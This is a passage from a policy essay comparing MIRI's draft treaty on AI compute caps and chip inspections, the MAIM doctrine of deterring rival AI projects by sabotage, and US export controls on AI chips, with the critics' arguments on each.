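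MIRI's *Summary* of the draft replies that many policies lack support and then gain it suddenly, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. It describes a gradual route in which the United States and China would begin by tracking chips at home and promising not to attack critical infrastructure with AI. Next they would set up secure channels between officials and notify each other of large training runs. Then they would test inspection methods together and negotiate limits. The direct channel for reporting incidents that the two governments discussed in 2026 would fit the second step.

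### Caps, chips and inspectors

The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether an AI could do that, so the draft forbids steps that might lead to one. Anyone who exceeds its limits without permission counts as trying to build a superintelligence.

An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring, and either country could veto its proposals. The body's Director-General could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it.

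The limits on training count FLOP, or floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps that make up a training run:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without telling anybody.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers have to hand over their code and give supervised access to their data. They may use only techniques on an approved list, and they need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present.
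- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal, apart from exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology.
- For models that existed before the agreement, the limit on further training is 10²³.

Developers already commonly exceed the limit of 10²⁴. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ for its model V3, and the drafters count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by the middle of 2025. They set it low to leave a margin for better algorithms. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

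Training on this scale takes thousands of chips, so the treaty would enforce its limits by regulating the chips. Within 120 days, every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own roughly that many. Large data centres could stay in place under private ownership, but owners of small clusters might have to move them to a larger facility and use them remotely. Each country would update its register of clusters every 90 days and get approval before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

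Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure power use, or rerun a declared job to see whether it gave the declared result. If they could not tell permitted work from forbidden training, the owner would have to switch the chips off. The draft also lists remote deactivation as a possible tool, which would give the two governments something like Buterin's switch, but without the three separate bodies in his proposal.

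The Technical Body would monitor the production of logic chips and high-bandwidth memory, as well as packaging, testing and assembly. Any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Council could also cap annual output so that no country could stockpile chips, leave the agreement and race ahead.

The drafters considered getting rid of the chips. With the factories intact, the world could replace its chips in about nine months. If governments closed the supply chain too, the drafters think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give everyone else plenty of time to respond if it cheated. But the world would lose the use of existing AI, so the drafters preferred to keep the chips and inspect them. That choice does more than any of their others to limit the economic damage, but it also creates most of the work for inspectors.

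### Why the cap has to keep falling

Suppose that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of a each year. A fixed cap then permits stronger models every year. To keep the permitted ability constant, the cap after t years has to be

T₀ / aᵗ,

where T₀ is the cap on the first day. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a workshop paper on what such agreements are for and how they might end, adds that better training data weaken a fixed cap in the same way.

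The drafters set a at 3, based on a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. Peter Barnett is one of the four drafters, so the range he took seriously had widened a great deal in nine months. The table includes 16, which is near the middle of that range in proportional terms.

| Yearly improvement | Fall in the cap after two years | Fall in the cap after five years |
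|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9-fold | 243-fold |
| 16× | 256-fold | About a million-fold |
| 60× | 3,600-fold | Nearly 800 million-fold |

At the lowest rate, inspectors who started with a limit of 10²⁴ would be enforcing a limit of about 4 × 10²¹ after five years. Training runs of that size did not even have to be reported when the treaty began. At 16× a year, the limit would fall that far in two years. These rates come from a period of unrestricted research and rapidly growing compute, so progress under a treaty would surely be slower, but nobody knows by how much.

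The treaty permits undeclared clusters of sixteen H100 chips. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so sixteen of them working half the time average about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, reaching the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations takes 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years. The drafters say two years because they assume 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast. When the treaty first takes effect, then, an undeclared cluster would need years to exceed the limit.

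If algorithms improve threefold a year, the owner of the same sixteen chips could match a 10²⁴ model from the treaty's first day in 16 months by starting a year into the treaty, in about eight weeks by starting after three years, and in six days by starting after five. To keep the training time at four years, regulators would have to shrink the largest unwatched cluster at the same rate as the cap. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so the limit would reach the size of one home computer once algorithms had improved 48- to 160-fold. That would take 3.5 to 4.6 years at 3× a year, 1.4 to 1.8 years at 16×, and about a year at 60×.

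The margin in the original cap would delay this. If a dangerous model needs 100 times more compute than the first-day cap allows, regulators gain 4.2 years if the compute required falls 3-fold each year, 1.7 years if it falls 16-fold, and just over a year if it falls 60-fold. A single discovery could use up much of the margin without warning. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required 7.2-fold in one step.

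Better algorithms would require the treaty to lower its limit on chips, but the limit already starts close to the lowest that inspectors can enforce. The drafters think that a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and that one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They set the limit at 16 partly because lower limits become less and less feasible. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and say that doing so would be morally undesirable in any case.

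Owners of small clusters could also combine them. A hundred people with sixteen H100s each could in principle reach 10²⁴ operations in about two weeks, if their internet connections were not a bottleneck. The draft treats such a network as a single illegal cluster, but each person's hardware would look legal to an inspector. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or having intelligence agencies look for these networks. Each measure would affect people the chip rules had left alone.

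The procedure for lowering the cap also has a weakness. At 3× a year the cap has to fall by about 9% a month, and at 16× by about 21%. The Director-General can make a cut at once, but the cap goes back up unless the United States and China both agree to keep the cut, and either may have a company that wants to do slightly more. The drafters could avoid this by writing an automatic yearly reduction into the treaty, but someone would still have to choose the rate from a range of 3× to 60×.

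Even with algorithms frozen, a pause becomes harder to maintain if the world keeps building chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that have agreed to stop. As compute grows, a secret project needs less time to catch up with the frozen frontier, so the other country has less time to respond. The agreement can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs neither country more than it gains from cooperating, which is 18.9 months in Gan's example. If both countries carry out equal, verified amounts of safety research, the period grows to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, and MIRI's limits on chip production are meant to stop the compute growth that drives the model. The result is still a useful warning about treaties that freeze training but let chip production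 continue.

### Watching people instead of machines

The drafters' solution is to slow algorithmic progress. For home computers to stay outside the treaty's scope for twenty years, progress would have to fall from 3× a year to between 1.2× and 1.3×, assuming no margin in the cap. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

The November draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the agreement harder to verify. It names four kinds:

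- training methods that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI, or dramatically cut the compute it needs;
- methods for training across many separate sites, or for evading the caps;
- advances in manufacturing AI-relevant chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Officials would classify this research as controlled or prohibited, and would monitor the controlled work. Nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach, publish or supply tools for prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate models or robots for specific tasks, would remain legal, and the drafters want to encourage it.

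Every country would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers working near the restricted areas and to impose penalties. As part of international monitoring, American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics or were now working close to them, and the researcher's own government could send an observer. Officials could also track these people's jobs and place auditors inside high-risk organisations, including former AI laboratories. Whistleblowers would receive protection from retaliation and an offer of asylum for themselves and their families.

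The number of people involved depends on where officials draw the line. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, the main chip companies employ around a million, and millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. The drafters argue that officials could track a large part of the top group, and that a government would find it hard to recruit such people for a secret project unnoticed.

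That is plausible while progress depends on a few thousand people with access to enormous computers. But the wording covers anyone who has previously worked on a restricted topic, and improving training methods was an ordinary academic subject until the treaty. On a plain reading, the initial list therefore includes a large share of the world's machine learning researchers, most of whom never intended to build a superintelligence. If small computers become sufficient, the people worth watching will no longer be just the few hundred. The drafters concede that developing a different kind of AI might take only a few researchers and commonly available hardware.

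Researchers can also move, and Barnett points out that interviews become useless if they relocate to countries that won't cooperate. An agency that knows only who employs a researcher would learn about the move too late, and would soon want to know about travel plans as well.

A newer difficulty for the research limits is that AI systems may be able to do the research themselves. Barnett warns that limits on human researchers would then achieve far less. In August 2025, the drafters judged that existing AI systems did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence much, so ordinary use could go on. But if AI is already speeding up its own development, as Amodei believes, inspectors would need to know what the models were working on, as well as whether anyone was training a new one.

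Controlling who runs AI models would be a much larger task than capping training. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive, and nobody has found a way to prove to another country that every copy has been deleted. He would therefore include models that substantially help with AI research among the dangerous ones that governments should prevent. In August 2026 he still considered existing systems safe to run, but if he is wrong, the treaty would have to cover small clusters immediately.

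### The draft that came with the book

MIRI's other draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The two drafts share most of their structure and use the same numbers. The annotations describe those numbers as guesses and note that 16 H100s is twice the limit the book describes as clearly safe. But the drafts differ on the five questions.

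| Question | The book's draft | The November draft |
|---|---|---|
| What does the rule forbid? | Large training runs; it restricts any improvement to frontier methods, and research on other kinds of AI | The same training runs; it restricts research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or weaken verification |
| Whom do the enforcers watch? | Owners of large clusters, chipmakers, and researchers, including their "whereabouts" | The same groups, but only the employment of researchers |
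| By what means? | Inspectors from a new international agency, whose silence for 30 days permits a medium-sized run | American and Chinese inspectors, who must approve each such run in writing |
| For how long? | Without limit, with a review every three years | Until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, with the same reviews |
| Who decides? | A council of 15 states, by majority | The United States and China, by consensus |

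The November draft includes less surveillance of people and a narrower research ban, but it gives the United States and China far more power over everyone else. In the book's version, the agency keeps what it learns about a declared training run confidential unless it finds a violation. Under the November draft, the Technical Body passes all its information to both governments, unfiltered. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized medical model would have to open its code to officials from the two countries where its strongest competitors are based.

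The book's voting rules make scope creep easier than the November version's do. The book's council has a quorum of ten members and decides by a majority of those present, so six governments could lower a threshold or extend the definition of restricted research. In the November version, neither superpower can widen the rules without the other's agreement, which protects against creep but also makes the falling cap hard to maintain.

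The November draft also weakens inspection. Both drafts allow up to twenty short-notice "challenge" inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. In the book's draft, a council approves them by majority. The November draft requires consensus, so China could veto an inspection in China, and the United States could veto one at home. The drafters expect each country to rely on its own satellites, spies and informants to watch the other. Those are the least limited methods in the treaty, since no international body decides what they target.

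### How narrow the regime would be

The drafters have a reasonable case that the rules are limited. People could keep using existing AI, and narrow AI could continue to improve. A cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the 10²² reporting level, so no hobbyist would break the rules by accident. Governments wouldn't take ownership of the data centres, and inspectors couldn't carry data out of a training facility. The drafters point out that federal inspectors already work full-time inside American nuclear plants and slaughterhouses, and that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear missiles despite deep distrust.

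They admit that a government could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers. They argue that having no treaty would be worse, because a private company may then build the first superintelligence, and between one and ten people might control it. This argument is strong if superintelligence is close and the treaty can stop it. Someone who doubts either of those things would be accepting certain surveillance to guard against a tyranny that might not happen.

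The objection about speech is harder to answer. The drafters' main precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 a magazine, *The Progressive*, wanted to publish what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, and the government sued to stop it. The government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violated freedom of speech. A ban on teaching and publishing AI methods would raise the same question. It would also affect far more people who already have the restricted knowledge, since few had it when the nuclear rule was imposed, while nearly five million people have taken one popular online course in AI.

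The drafters also argue that governments can restrict research, noting that the United States treated encryption as a weapon for export purposes until 1996 and that officials placed hundreds of secrecy orders on patents related to cryptography. A critic would reply that this shows governments restricting the wrong research, because the same techniques now protect online payments and much of the secure infrastructure that Buterin wants.

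The ban creates a problem for scientists because research on a specific use of AI is often also research on AI in general. Suppose a doctor's research group finds a way to train a model to read X-rays with a tenth of the usual compute. The project is legal, but the method may work for any model. The draft treaty includes secure channels for reporting and containing such "inadvertent discoveries". The group would have to report its result and might not be allowed to publish the most important part.

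The ban on improving chip manufacturing would have the widest effects. The kinds of factories that make AI chips also make phone processors and most other advanced chips. The ban would halt progress in much of that industry too, unless officials could separate improvements that help AI from those that don't. The drafters hope for negligible damage outside AI, but I doubt officials could make this distinction reliably.

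Most of this growth would be follow-up enforcement rather than scope creep, because the drafters announce it in advance. They say that officials may have to lower the 16-chip limit and extend the research rules to other kinds of AI, and they explain why. Legislators would therefore know about the restrictions on researchers when they vote for the treaty.

Scope creep would begin if officials used the system for another purpose. The draft guards against this in its rules on military action, which exclude territorial gains and regime change. Its protection for researchers is weaker, providing only that reports should keep sensitive information confidential as far as possible. That provision would not stop an intelligence service from asking a foreign engineer about his employer's products, or trying to recruit him, during an interview about training methods.

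### Outsiders and the way out

Countries that didn't join would lose access to AI chips and the machines for making them. The November draft also requires members to track and authorise sales of other advanced chips to non-members, including any made with 28-nanometre technology or better. Most phones and laptops contain such chips. This is the agreement's widest control over ordinary devices, and it would affect people whose governments hadn't signed.

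If an outsider or a member seemed to be building a superintelligence, a state could take "Protective Actions". The state should normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that it could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. It would have to publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop once the coalition had verified the threat was over. The Council would review the attack, but one member could launch it alone on "credible evidence". The draft treaty bases this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model isn't an armed attack in any ordinary sense, so outsiders would have good grounds to reject the claim.

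The treaty has no fixed end date. The drafters suggest lifting it when alignment researchers have a record of success over several years, experts agree that their methods work, and governments have strong controls against misuse. An internationally monitored project would then develop AI cautiously. World leaders might also want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power first, which could postpone the end indefinitely. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that how such agreements weaken or end has received little attention.

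Some of these conditions may conflict with the treaty's own rules. Researchers would have to build their record on models below the cap, yet the drafters expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in much more capable systems. If the researchers need stronger models, somebody has to grant them an exception, and they would then be the only people in the world allowed to work near the frontier. Lifting the treaty altogether would require both American and Chinese agreement. Either country could refuse, for instance because it wanted to keep its veto over everyone else's computers.

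Under the book's draft treaty, a member could leave on twelve months' notice, but it would have to put its clusters and chipmaking machines under the agency's control or disable them permanently. It could still be attacked afterwards if it tried to resume the banned activity. Small countries would probably have to comply, but nobody could force the United States or China to give up its data centres in the same way. If either of them left, the other would have to fall back on sabotage, which was already possible without a treaty.

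## Sabotaging rival AI projects

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang expect states to threaten their rivals' data centres, even if they have signed no treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. No state tries to dominate the others through AI, because each expects its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They think states will drift into such a standoff and that governments should work to keep it stable.

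Unlike a pivotal act, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) doesn't require a powerful AI, and it should leave at least two powers in place, with none in charge of the others. But the threat of sabotage has to last as long as anyone could still build a superintelligence.

### How the threat works

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that sabotaging a rival's AI project can be self-defence. A state with sole access to a superintelligence, it argues, could invent weapons faster than other countries could counter them, and might even neutralise their nuclear forces. An American promise not to do this would do little to reassure Russia. If the state lost control of its AI, its allies would be in danger too.

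They also think sabotage is feasible, because the leading projects need huge data centres that give off too much heat to go underground easily, and most laboratories have lax security. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. Research in which AI merely assists people wouldn't count. If thousands of AIs were designing their successors, a few months' lead could become overwhelming.

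A worried state would start with covert sabotage of a rival's AI project. If the project went on, the state could move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating in steps gives the rival several chances to back down.

The name MAIM imitates Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower dared to launch its nuclear weapons because enough of the other's would survive to destroy it. The resemblance is loose, because under MAD a state strikes back after an attack, while under MAIM it strikes first, to stop something its rival hasn't finished. Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, is one of MAIM's main critics. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this inverts the logic of MAD, which kept the peace by making a first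 strike pointless. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and say they used MAD only as a teaching aid.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't expect the standoff to stay stable without help. They want governments to meet several conditions:

- Each side knows that the other is ready to sabotage, so that nobody mistakes an attack on an AI project for the start of a wider war.
- States stop smugglers from supplying AI chips to rogue regimes and extremists, whom threats might not restrain.
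- States improve their cyberattacks, so that they rarely need missiles.
- Companies build data centres far from cities.
- Inspectors, eventually with AI tools, help to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services.
- Nobody protects an AI project so well that rivals can no longer disable it.

The last condition has a precedent in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable. It is nearly the reverse of Buterin's plan to make computers hard to break into. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should oppose the strictest level of computer security for AI projects, because rivals need to see inside them.

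A laboratory that Chinese spies can enter is probably open to other thieves too. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think China could very likely steal an American model already. A defender of MAIM commented under their article that theft is arguably a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft may be the least destructive form, but it leaves two states with the dangerous model instead of one.

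### What one attack would buy

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM can hold back destabilising projects "for some years", until states have a more verifiable arrangement. They don't claim that an attack would settle anything permanently, and they compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which they describe as "ongoing".

MIRI has no objection in principle to threatening data centres. In 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an international ban whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". But MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would probably only delay a determined state. Developers watch a training run closely, so they may notice interference early and return to an earlier saved version of the model. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have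 reached. A data centre's owners might limit a similar attack by turning off the power. In war games that the essay describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other and both continued more slowly. The essay acknowledges that this is a small sample.

Repeated attacks would delay a rival for longer. If each one sets the rival back three months, one attack a year takes away a quarter of its working time and stretches a two-year project to about two years and eight months. Two attacks a year stretch it to about four years. To stop the project altogether, the saboteur would have to attack every three months, and the rival would learn something about defence from each attack.

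The calculation leaves out the purpose of a threat, which is to change the rival's mind. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes a scenario with no sabotage because states voluntarily avoid provocative projects. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, and the second state at least had a chance of finishing it.

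Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage should apply only to especially risky methods, such as recursive self-improvement. A state could then avoid attack by developing AI more cautiously, without abandoning its programme. This is a good answer to Rehman, but it works only if the rule is narrow and each side can see whether the other is following it.

MIRI expects the threat to grow instead. If sabotage can only delay a project that promises world dominance, the prospect of delay won't deter the rival, so the saboteur will have to threaten things the rival values more. In deterrence terms, the saboteur moves from denial, which makes the forbidden act fail, to punishment, which makes the rival regret the act even if it succeeds. The targets of punishment need not be limited to AI chips or data centres.

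### What a rival can see

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a company can automate its research gradually, handing a little more of the work to AI each month without ever doing anything that would obviously justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. When Amodei said in 2026 that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, he was describing a project somewhere along this path, but it would be hard to say how far.

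Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work. American generals have indicated that they might answer a very destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested exactly where the line is. Wildeford and Delaney use nearly the same fact against MAIM, arguing that China has good reason not to sabotage an American laboratory if the United States might answer a cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Both arguments seem fair to me, because vague threats deter, and they may deter the saboteur as much as the developer.

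In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons why states may misjudge each other's progress. First, spies would mostly count chips and data centres, although better algorithms or training data may matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with a strong model that it said it had developed cheaply. Second, progress may come too quickly to verify. Third, states would have to watch many laboratories at many sites. Fourth, the spying itself can provoke a crisis, partly because a spy who learns how far a rival has got may also steal its methods.

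A state that sees ambiguous signs can wait for better evidence or attack. If it waits and the signs are real, it may lose everything. Each side knows the other faces this choice, so each has a reason to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave time to check. MIRI replies that the margin would still be thin, because a state that waits for the recursion to begin is reacting at the last possible moment.

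Inspection would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand it. MIRI objects that this is circular, because states can't credibly threaten to punish conduct they can't see, and they need inspections to see it. A state could avoid this problem by threatening visible targets, such as ordinary data centres or assets unconnected with AI, but it would then be using force to get information about projects that might be harmless.

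### One data centre, then ten

Suppose State A learns that State B is about to start fully automated AI research in a data centre with 100,000 chips. A disables the site with a cyberattack. B's engineers repair what they can, buy replacements for the rest, and spread the work over ten sites with 10,000 chips each. Splitting the work slows them down, because distant sites exchange data less quickly, but the project continues.

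MIRI's treaty drafters thought that a site with 10,000 chips was probably still easy to find, but A would also have to know which sites matter. Say that B has 200 data centres of about that size, and ten belong to the project. A's intelligence service identifies nine of the ten, but also wrongly suspects 19 of the other 190. If A attacks all 28 and each attack has an 80% chance of working, it can expect to disable about seven of the project's sites and about 15 unrelated data centres. It can't stop the whole project, because it missed the tenth site, and its chance of disabling all nine sites it found is only about 13%, compared with 80% for the original site.

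The numbers are invented, and a good spy inside the project could give A the correct list. B could also spread the work over a hundred sites of 1,000 chips each, and MIRI's drafters were not sure anyone could find such sites. Iraq's nuclear programme after the 1981 Israeli air strike is the nearest historical test of whether an attacked project goes into hiding.

| Question | At the first attack | After B spreads out |
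|---|---|---|
| What does the rule forbid? | Fully automated AI research | Also hiding, dispersing or hardening the computers that could do it |
| Whom do the enforcers watch? | One project and its staff | Operators of 200 data centres, their suppliers and the project's former staff |
| By what means? | Espionage and one covert attack | Constant espionage, repeated attacks and demands for inspection |
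| For how long? | Until the attack is over | Until B gives up or the two states agree on verification |
| Who decides? | A's government, in secret | A's government, in secret, with poorer information |

The first row changes because A has to treat B's precautions as offences. MAIM's supporters say so openly. The defender who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that a state could threaten a project just for trying to build a large underground data centre, and hoped that states which valued the standoff would agree to keep their computers concentrated. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival that hardens its projects and refuses to negotiate would give "ample confirmation" of belligerent intentions.

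A government can have innocent reasons to harden a data centre, including the fear of sabotage that MAIM creates. Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure so that no enemy would expect to gain from attacking it. A government that followed his advice for purely defensive reasons would look like an aggressor to one that followed Hendrycks and Khoja's advice.

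The fifth answer barely changes, but it is a weakness of the scheme from the beginning. MIRI's treaty would require an attacker to publish its reasons and a council to review the attack. Under MAIM, a government can act on secret intelligence and deny that it acted. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that deterrence doesn't depend on anyone knowing who was responsible. That may be true, but the owner of a wrongly disabled data centre would have nobody to complain to. Several states could also play A's part. If three of them were watching B, the most easily alarmed would set the real limit on B's research.

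### Chips and staff

If A can't find every site, it can try to cut off what the sites need. The escalation described in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* ends with destroying data centres or the AI chip supply chain. Hendrycks and Khoja say that powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. But TSMC makes nearly all of the world's leading-edge AI chips, so an attack on its factories would hurt countries that had no part in the dispute, and probably the attacker as well.

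Efforts to stop a rival AI project can involve people early on. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists the professional activities of AI scientists among the things for states to observe. Delaney lists actions China might take to stop an American project, though he doesn't recommend them, and they include assassinating leading researchers. He ranks this as less severe than missile strikes on data centres, so on his ordering the targets could widen from machines to people before any missile strike. His list ends with nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would ruin electronics across the United States. He considers the later steps much less likely.

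Most of this widening is follow-up enforcement. Repeat attacks, searches for dispersed sites and pressure on chip supplies all follow from the decision to stop an unwilling rival, and MAIM's supporters mention most of them. But it would be scope creep if A's intelligence service passed B's commercial secrets to A's companies, or if A used the threat of sabotage to win a trade dispute. Nothing in the scheme prevents either. The spies would already be in place, and no outsider could check how they used what they found.

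MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Satellites can detect a data centre but not how much of its research is automated, so an early line would need fewer spies inside laboratories. It would also leave more time to respond. But it would cover every large AI project, not just the reckless ones. The reply to Rehman would then fail, because a state that complied would lose its programme. MAIM's supporters therefore have to choose between a narrow line that requires deep espionage and a visible one that requires a broad ban, unless inspectors can get inside the laboratories, which negotiated limits could allow.

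### Would governments do it?

Delaney estimates a roughly 25% chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. He puts the chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has a superintelligence at 70%, the chance that China then sabotages American projects effectively at 60%, and the chance that the United States backs down at 60%. These are one researcher's judgements, and he treats them as largely independent. Even if MAIM succeeds by his measure, the delay could be far shorter than the decades MIRI wants. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), deterrence is likely to be temporary because hardware and algorithms will keep improving. Deterrence also works only if the people in charge already believe in it, so a leader who hasn't heard of it or doesn't take it seriously could provoke an attack by mistake.

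MAIM's critics at RAND worry more that it could lead to war than that it would fail. Mazarr and his colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat of sabotage isn't credible. If both sides believed it anyway, the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They expect states to spy on each other and consider sabotage in any case, and argue that agreed steps and open communication would make mistakes less likely.

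They have a point about the spying, but MAIM could still make matters worse by leading governments to see an attack on a civilian laboratory as legitimate. Much depends on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to emerge unevenly over many small steps, so that neither side could win total victory at any single moment. In that case the United States and China could promise not to attack each other's AI and invest in withstanding whatever harm AI does. Frelinger and Mueller, also writing for RAND, favour resilience over any attempt to restrict the pace of progress in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). This would require far less policing of foreign laboratories, but the race would continue, and resilience would not help if the first unsafe system killed everyone.

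No government appears to have publicly adopted MAIM as policy, and none seems to have formally rejected it. Hendrycks and Khoja conceded in September 2025 that most people did not yet see building a superintelligence as a grave escalation. The CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of Hendrycks's centre, has urged policymakers to implement the strategy. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) cites MAIM's premise as an example of the hype about AI and deterrence. In early 2026, Mazarr wrote that neither the American nor the Chinese side seemed to be thinking this way. Bessent's listed aims for the two countries' talks later that year included a direct channel for reporting incidents, which MAIM's supporters would welcome, but no threat to either side's projects. A government that had adopted MAIM would have reasons to keep its sabotage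 plans secret, but the threat could only deter rivals who knew about it.

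## United States export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips away from China by law instead of sabotage. This is the largest real attempt to deny a rival AI hardware, so it is useful evidence about how such controls change. It is much milder than MIRI's treaty, because American companies may still sell the same chips to most of the world and China may make its own if it can. Even so, officials have rewritten the rules almost every year, sometimes widening and sometimes loosening them.

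### A limit and the chips that passed it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. They required a licence to send China an advanced AI chip or a computer containing one, and BIS would normally refuse to grant it. The rules also covered machines for making advanced chips, goods for Chinese supercomputers, and Americans who helped Chinese factories produce the most advanced chips. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS argued that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens.

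These limits applied only to China, but BIS was already asking the public whether "a broader or different scope of control" was warranted for the chips. It had not consulted the public before the rules took effect. A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it explained that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment.

At first, a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both computing performance and interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Bandwidth matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Nvidia designed its chips for China to stay within the interconnect limit, so they could exceed the performance limit without a licence. The first big expansion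 of the controls was therefore largely a response to legal conduct.

On 17 October 2023, BIS dropped the interconnect limit and introduced a test of "performance density", a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by its area. TPP is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. The 2023 rules put a chip in the most restricted class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92.

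The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the density test is meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Suppose a chip has a TPP of 4,800, an area of 800 square millimetres and therefore a density of 6. If a designer splits it into three, each piece has a TPP of 1,600 and the same density, so all three remain restricted. Splitting it into four gives pieces with a TPP of 1,200, which pass, but the buyer must connect four times as many chips.

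BIS also created a second class for weaker chips, covering those with a TPP of 2,400 or more and a density of at least 1.6, and those with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2. Export Compliance Daily quotes BIS as saying that chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training AI with military applications. For some chips just below the main limit, exporters could notify BIS and wait up to 25 days to learn whether they needed a licence. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, also came in just under the new limits.

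CSET notes that the new tests covered powerful gaming chips and some weaker data-centre chips, as well as the chips that train leading AI models. BIS exempted most consumer products but required notice of exports of a few high-end gaming chips. One company's redesign therefore led to closer monitoring of products that the controls were not originally meant to cover.

### More countries, more parts

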